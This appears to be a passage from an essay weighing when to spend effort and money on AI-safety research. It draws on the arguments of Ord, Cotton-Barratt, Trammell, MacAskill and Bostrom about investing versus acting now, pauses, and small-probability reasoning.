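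Early dates also deserve more weight than their probability alone would justify, because people will have less time to prepare for them. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in the following 50. Since nobody knows how hard the problem is, the paper assumes that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will do before they need the answer.

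He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the total effort was ten times smaller. Multiplied together, these make work for the early dates about 3.3 times as valuable as work for the late ones. A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, made it only about two-thirds as valuable. The estimates varied widely (the one for total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30), so the result shows little more than that neither kind of work is hugely better than the other.

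The same reasoning has a larger effect on Clare's dates, which span millions of years. If people put the same effort into the problem every year until the event, about 90% of the value of a unit of work done now comes from her 1 in 60 chance that the event happens within a century. In the log-uniform distribution, each tenfold stretch of time has the same probability as the one before but allows ten times as much work, so a unit of today's work is worth a tenth as much if the event falls in the later stretch.

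### The case for waiting

Later researchers will know more about the machines they have to make safe. Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called our difficulty in seeing distant problems clearly "nearsightedness". A person might spend ten years on a danger that turns out to be minor, or on a solution others would have found anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

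The history of AI since then supports him. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that large language models did not exist nine years earlier, so anyone who designed detailed safeguards in 2014 had to guess what kind of machine would need them.

Later people may also have more money. The economist Philip Trammell argues that donors who care equally about all generations should often invest their money and give it away later. In the Ramsey formula, part of the interest rate compensates lenders for their impatience. A patient donor earns this part without giving up anything they value. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century.

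Benjamin Franklin tried something similar in 1790, when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, mostly to lend to young tradesmen, with the last of the money to be released after 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million.

But a fund can fail, or its trustees can divert the money. If the chance of losing the fund is 2% each year, the average result after a century falls from $130 million to about $17 million. At 5% a year, the average is less than the donor put in. And the money is useless for preparation if the intelligence arrives before anyone spends it.

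### What cannot wait

Some work takes a long time no matter how much money people have. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey must stand before workers can start the next. If a problem needs ten stages of research that take five years each, a society that starts with ten years' warning will finish only two. He is unsure how much research has this structure, and notes that examples from business suggest delays of a couple of years at most.

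He also argued that people should set their direction, train and recruit early, because the benefits last longer or multiply. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later. In 2014 he therefore advised building general skills and resources first and leaving most of the research on specific dangers for later decades. That advice relied partly on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and it would have been worse if such AI had arrived in 2020.

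Early choices can also determine which later ones are possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that rivals need to agree to share power before very advanced AI exists. While nobody knows who will lead, each rival has a reason to protect whoever comes second, because any of them could be second. The eventual leader may no longer have that reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up research much more than human deliberation, which could leave people less time to make decisions. For example, at ten times the historical pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

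Suppose a donor can fund safety research now or invest the money at 5% for 30 years. By then it will have grown to 4.3 times its original value, and if Ord's factor of ten is right, each dollar will also achieve ten times as much. Waiting is therefore 43 times as good if the intelligence arrives after the money is spent, and worthless if it arrives before. In Clare's distribution, slightly more than half of the chance that it arrives in the next century falls after year 30, so waiting is about 22 times as good overall. But if the field has grown twentyfold by then, one more dollar will add only a twentieth as much, and the two choices are nearly equal.

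Whether Clare should spend now or later depends on how the chance of arrival is spread within the century, not on whether she puts the total at 1 in 60 or at 60%. The total helps her decide whether to spend on the problem at all. If four-fifths of the chance fell in the first 30 years, the same assumptions would make acting now more than twice as good as waiting.

### Asteroids and Mars

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher then at Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet landed.

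*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) takes his comparison literally. It describes 100 colonists on Mars, a population that doubles every 20 years, and room for ten billion people. If the colonists ignore the problem until the planet is three-quarters full, they will have only six years left, after having had more than four and a half centuries to act. (On these assumptions, the correct figures are about eight years and 520.) The example shows the danger of waiting for a high threshold before acting. But colonists who took a census every decade would see the limit coming centuries ahead, and nobody can measure so easily how far off a smarter-than-human machine is.

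Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He asked whether we would think it too soon to worry if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong problem for his Mars analogy, because AI research was more like a plan to move everyone there without considering what they would breathe.

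Both comparisons assume we know roughly when the problem will arrive. Russell's asteroid has a known date within a lifetime, and Ng's problem is centuries away. Clare's position is closer to that of astronomers in early 2025, when they found that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, might hit the Earth in 2032, with an estimated chance that peaked at about 3%. Observatories around the world tracked it, but the astronomers did not launch a spacecraft to deflect it. Within weeks, better measurements had almost ruled out a collision.

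Cheap measurement is a sensible first response to a chance of that size. With AI, however, we may not learn the date in time even if we keep observing. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the event is upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He also warns ministers that uncertainty doesn't entitle them to assume whichever credible date they prefer. He compares ministers who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't.

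Fear of embarrassment can also delay preparation. Cotton-Barratt observes that if early arrival has a 1% chance, people who prepare for it will look foolish 99% of the time. In *Aaronson on Singularity*, Hanson suggested that academics neglected the subject mainly because they thought it silly. If they are wrong, their neglect makes the work of those who do study it more valuable.

### Is our time unusually influential?

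The case for investing is stronger if later people will have better opportunities to shape the future. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that they probably will. If humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, then before looking at the evidence we should give our century a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. Strong evidence could overcome those odds, but MacAskill doubted that arguments about AI and other risks were reliable enough. He added that people's ability to improve the long-run future had grown as they learned more, which is a reason to expect it to keep growing.

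Ord replied that the starting probability should favour early centuries. Humanity can die out only once, and if an event permanently settles how the future will go, nobody later can be as influential as the people who faced it. If we know only that about 50 centuries have passed since the invention of writing without such an event, Laplace's rule gives a 1/52 chance, or about 2%, of one in the next century. That is nearly 200 times as high as MacAskill's figure.

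Others replied that our time is visibly unusual. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and growth at that rate could last for only a small part of a million years. This is good evidence that technology is changing faster now than it will in most centuries, but rapid change does not necessarily give people influence over what happens later.

Spending now can make sense even if our century isn't the most influential of all. A donor choosing between spending now and spending in 2080 only has to compare those two dates. If the most influential century is 400,000 years away, no fund will last long enough to reach it. So although MacAskill's argument is a good reason to doubt grand claims about our place in history, it is a weak reason to save money for later.

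### Whether to hasten or delay it

Governments and companies can hasten or delay the arrival of a smarter-than-human machine. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth delaying the settlement of our supercluster of galaxies by over 10 million years. He concluded this even though he estimated that the supercluster could support 10²³ biological people at a time, so that each second's delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

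Suppose that people will live well for T years if they survive to settle the galaxies, that the chance of this is p, and that each of those years is equally valuable. A delay of d years leaves T − d of them. Accepting the delay to raise the chance by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(p + 0.01)(T − d) > pT.

If the time available, T, is a billion years and the chance of survival rises from 99% to 100%, a delay, d, of up to 10 million years is worth accepting. If the chance rises from 50% to 51%, d can be nearly 20 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom's figure is a low estimate.

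Population size does not affect this result, because a thousand times as many people would multiply both sides by a thousand. The length of the future has a large effect. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting for a rise from 99% to 100%.

| Assumption about the future | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| A billion good years | 10 million years |
| A million good years | 10,000 years |
| A constant extinction risk of 1 in 1,300 a year | 13 years |
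| A discount on later welfare of 1% a year | 1 year |

The argument also assumes that extra lives add value, that we can add up welfare across people, and that waiting is safe. By Ord's estimate of the risks other than AI, humanity would face about 0.08 percentage points of extinction risk in each year of waiting. If a safe machine would remove those risks, a pause lowers the total risk only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than that each year.

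### The interests of people alive now

Much less delay makes sense if we count only people who already exist, because they will die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building such a machine to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the machine kills everyone, launching it at once increases life expectancy if

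(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The figure depends heavily on the medical assumption. If the machine added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33%. Most people also don't value extra years in simple proportion. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom's more detailed models account for this, as well as for impatience and progress in safety, and under them waiting is often the better choice.

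In a simplified version, people should wait as long as each year of waiting reduces the danger by more than they lose through deaths that year. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the machine would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if started today, and research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the danger falls to about 20%, which takes about nine years. At that point, another year of research would reduce the danger by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die and miss an 80% chance of success, which is also a loss of two points.

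Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the machine exists, because researchers can then test it directly. He therefore often favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best wait would be shorter for old and sick people than for the young. If effective treatments for ageing arrived first, waiting longer would do everyone less harm.

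In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its calculation to support acceleration, even though it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, but that it might be part of a more complicated one.

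The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient consents to an operation and risks only their own life, while whoever launches such a machine risks everyone's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than is best for humanity. An elderly ruler or company founder might therefore launch too soon even with an accurate estimate of the danger.

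None of this gives Ann a reason to hurry, because she expects everyone alive today to be dead long before the machine could treat them.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Some staff have gone further than their employers. NDTV reported the same month that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans.

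These statements show that people close to the work take an early date seriously. They are weaker evidence that anyone will slow down, since a company can let evaluators in and keep working at the same speed. Each company also has a reason to want its rivals to stop first.

How much a pause must reduce the danger from AI to be worthwhile depends heavily on whether future generations count morally. If the danger is now 10% and only existing people count, a year's pause has to cut it by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly a quarter of the total. If future generations count and Ord's figures are right, a cut of less than 0.1 points is enough. People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about a pause on moral grounds alone.

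A pause might also fail to improve safety. Bostrom warns that work could move to secret programmes or less careful countries, and that a pause called too early could make people unwilling to accept one later. He also warns that computers would keep improving during the pause, so progress might be dangerously fast when it resumed. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, with inspections and a condition for ending it. They are stronger objections to a pause by one company than to one that all the leading companies and governments observe.

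### Does a tiny chance justify anything?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom held that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on when we do it. Critics reply that reasoning like this could justify almost anything. In a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to save a trillion trillion lives with magic. By this reasoning, you should hand it over even if you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, because the expected number of lives saved is still enormous.

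The case for early research doesn't have to take this form. Clare puts the chance of a near date at 1 in 60. If the research lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, the chance that it prevents a disaster is about 1 in 24,000, which is enough to match the health programme without counting anybody born after the machine arrives. Societies often spend money on dangers that unlikely. An individual's share of the effect would be much smaller, but so is one voter's share of an election, and people don't regard elections as a Pascal's mugging for that reason.

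The objection is much stronger against projects whose whole value comes from trillions of future people. It also applies to one step in Bostrom's 2003 paper, where he argued that technological forecasts are so unreliable that it would be unwise to assign less than a 1% chance to people alive in 2003 surviving to enjoy the settlement of space. Doubt about forecasts is a reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it can't justify giving every hopeful scenario a 1% chance, because more than a hundred of them are mutually exclusive.

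People who justify a project by a small probability that it will help should give evidence for the steps behind that estimate. Researchers can test whether a method makes today's models behave more safely, but nobody can test whether a monument would guide engineers in a million years, and it might do as much harm as good. Supporters of a project should also be able to say what result would make them abandon it.

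### What follows for a person, a funder and a government

A young researcher who shares Ben's view has a good reason to work on safety now, if the work suits them. Under Ann's view, they should choose some other useful career. Under Clare's view, people with unusual talent for safety work should pursue it, and everyone else should build skills that would also be valuable in other fields. Even people who expect smarter-than-human AI to arrive early need not abandon slow projects. Ord puts the chance of AI that transforms the world within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

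A funder can spread money across possible dates in a way that one person cannot spread a career. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that people who can start work immediately on the danger of an AI takeover should concentrate on dates a few years away, while funders may achieve more by preparing for dates closer to ten years away. Researchers take time to train, and a rushed programme may have too few of them to use the money well. On Ben's view, a funder should spend most of the money within a couple of decades and keep some to use when the machines are better understood. On Clare's view, a funder should pay for a small field of research and put most of the money into causes whose benefits are clearer. On Ann's view, a funder should pay for nothing aimed specifically at the machines, though reducing the risk of extinction would still help people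 now and later.

A government that accepts Ben's view should pay for safety research and independent tests of new models, and negotiate with its rivals before it needs their agreement. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, Ord considers both a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China possible. A government that accepts Clare's view should at least require companies to report dangerous abilities and keep enough experts to understand the reports. These measures cost little, and the government can expand them if the evidence changes. A long ban would be much harder to justify at 1 in 60, because its drawbacks would begin at once and the danger would probably not appear for thousands of years. Ann's government could take no action on AI and spend the money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, which could kill its citizens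 this century.
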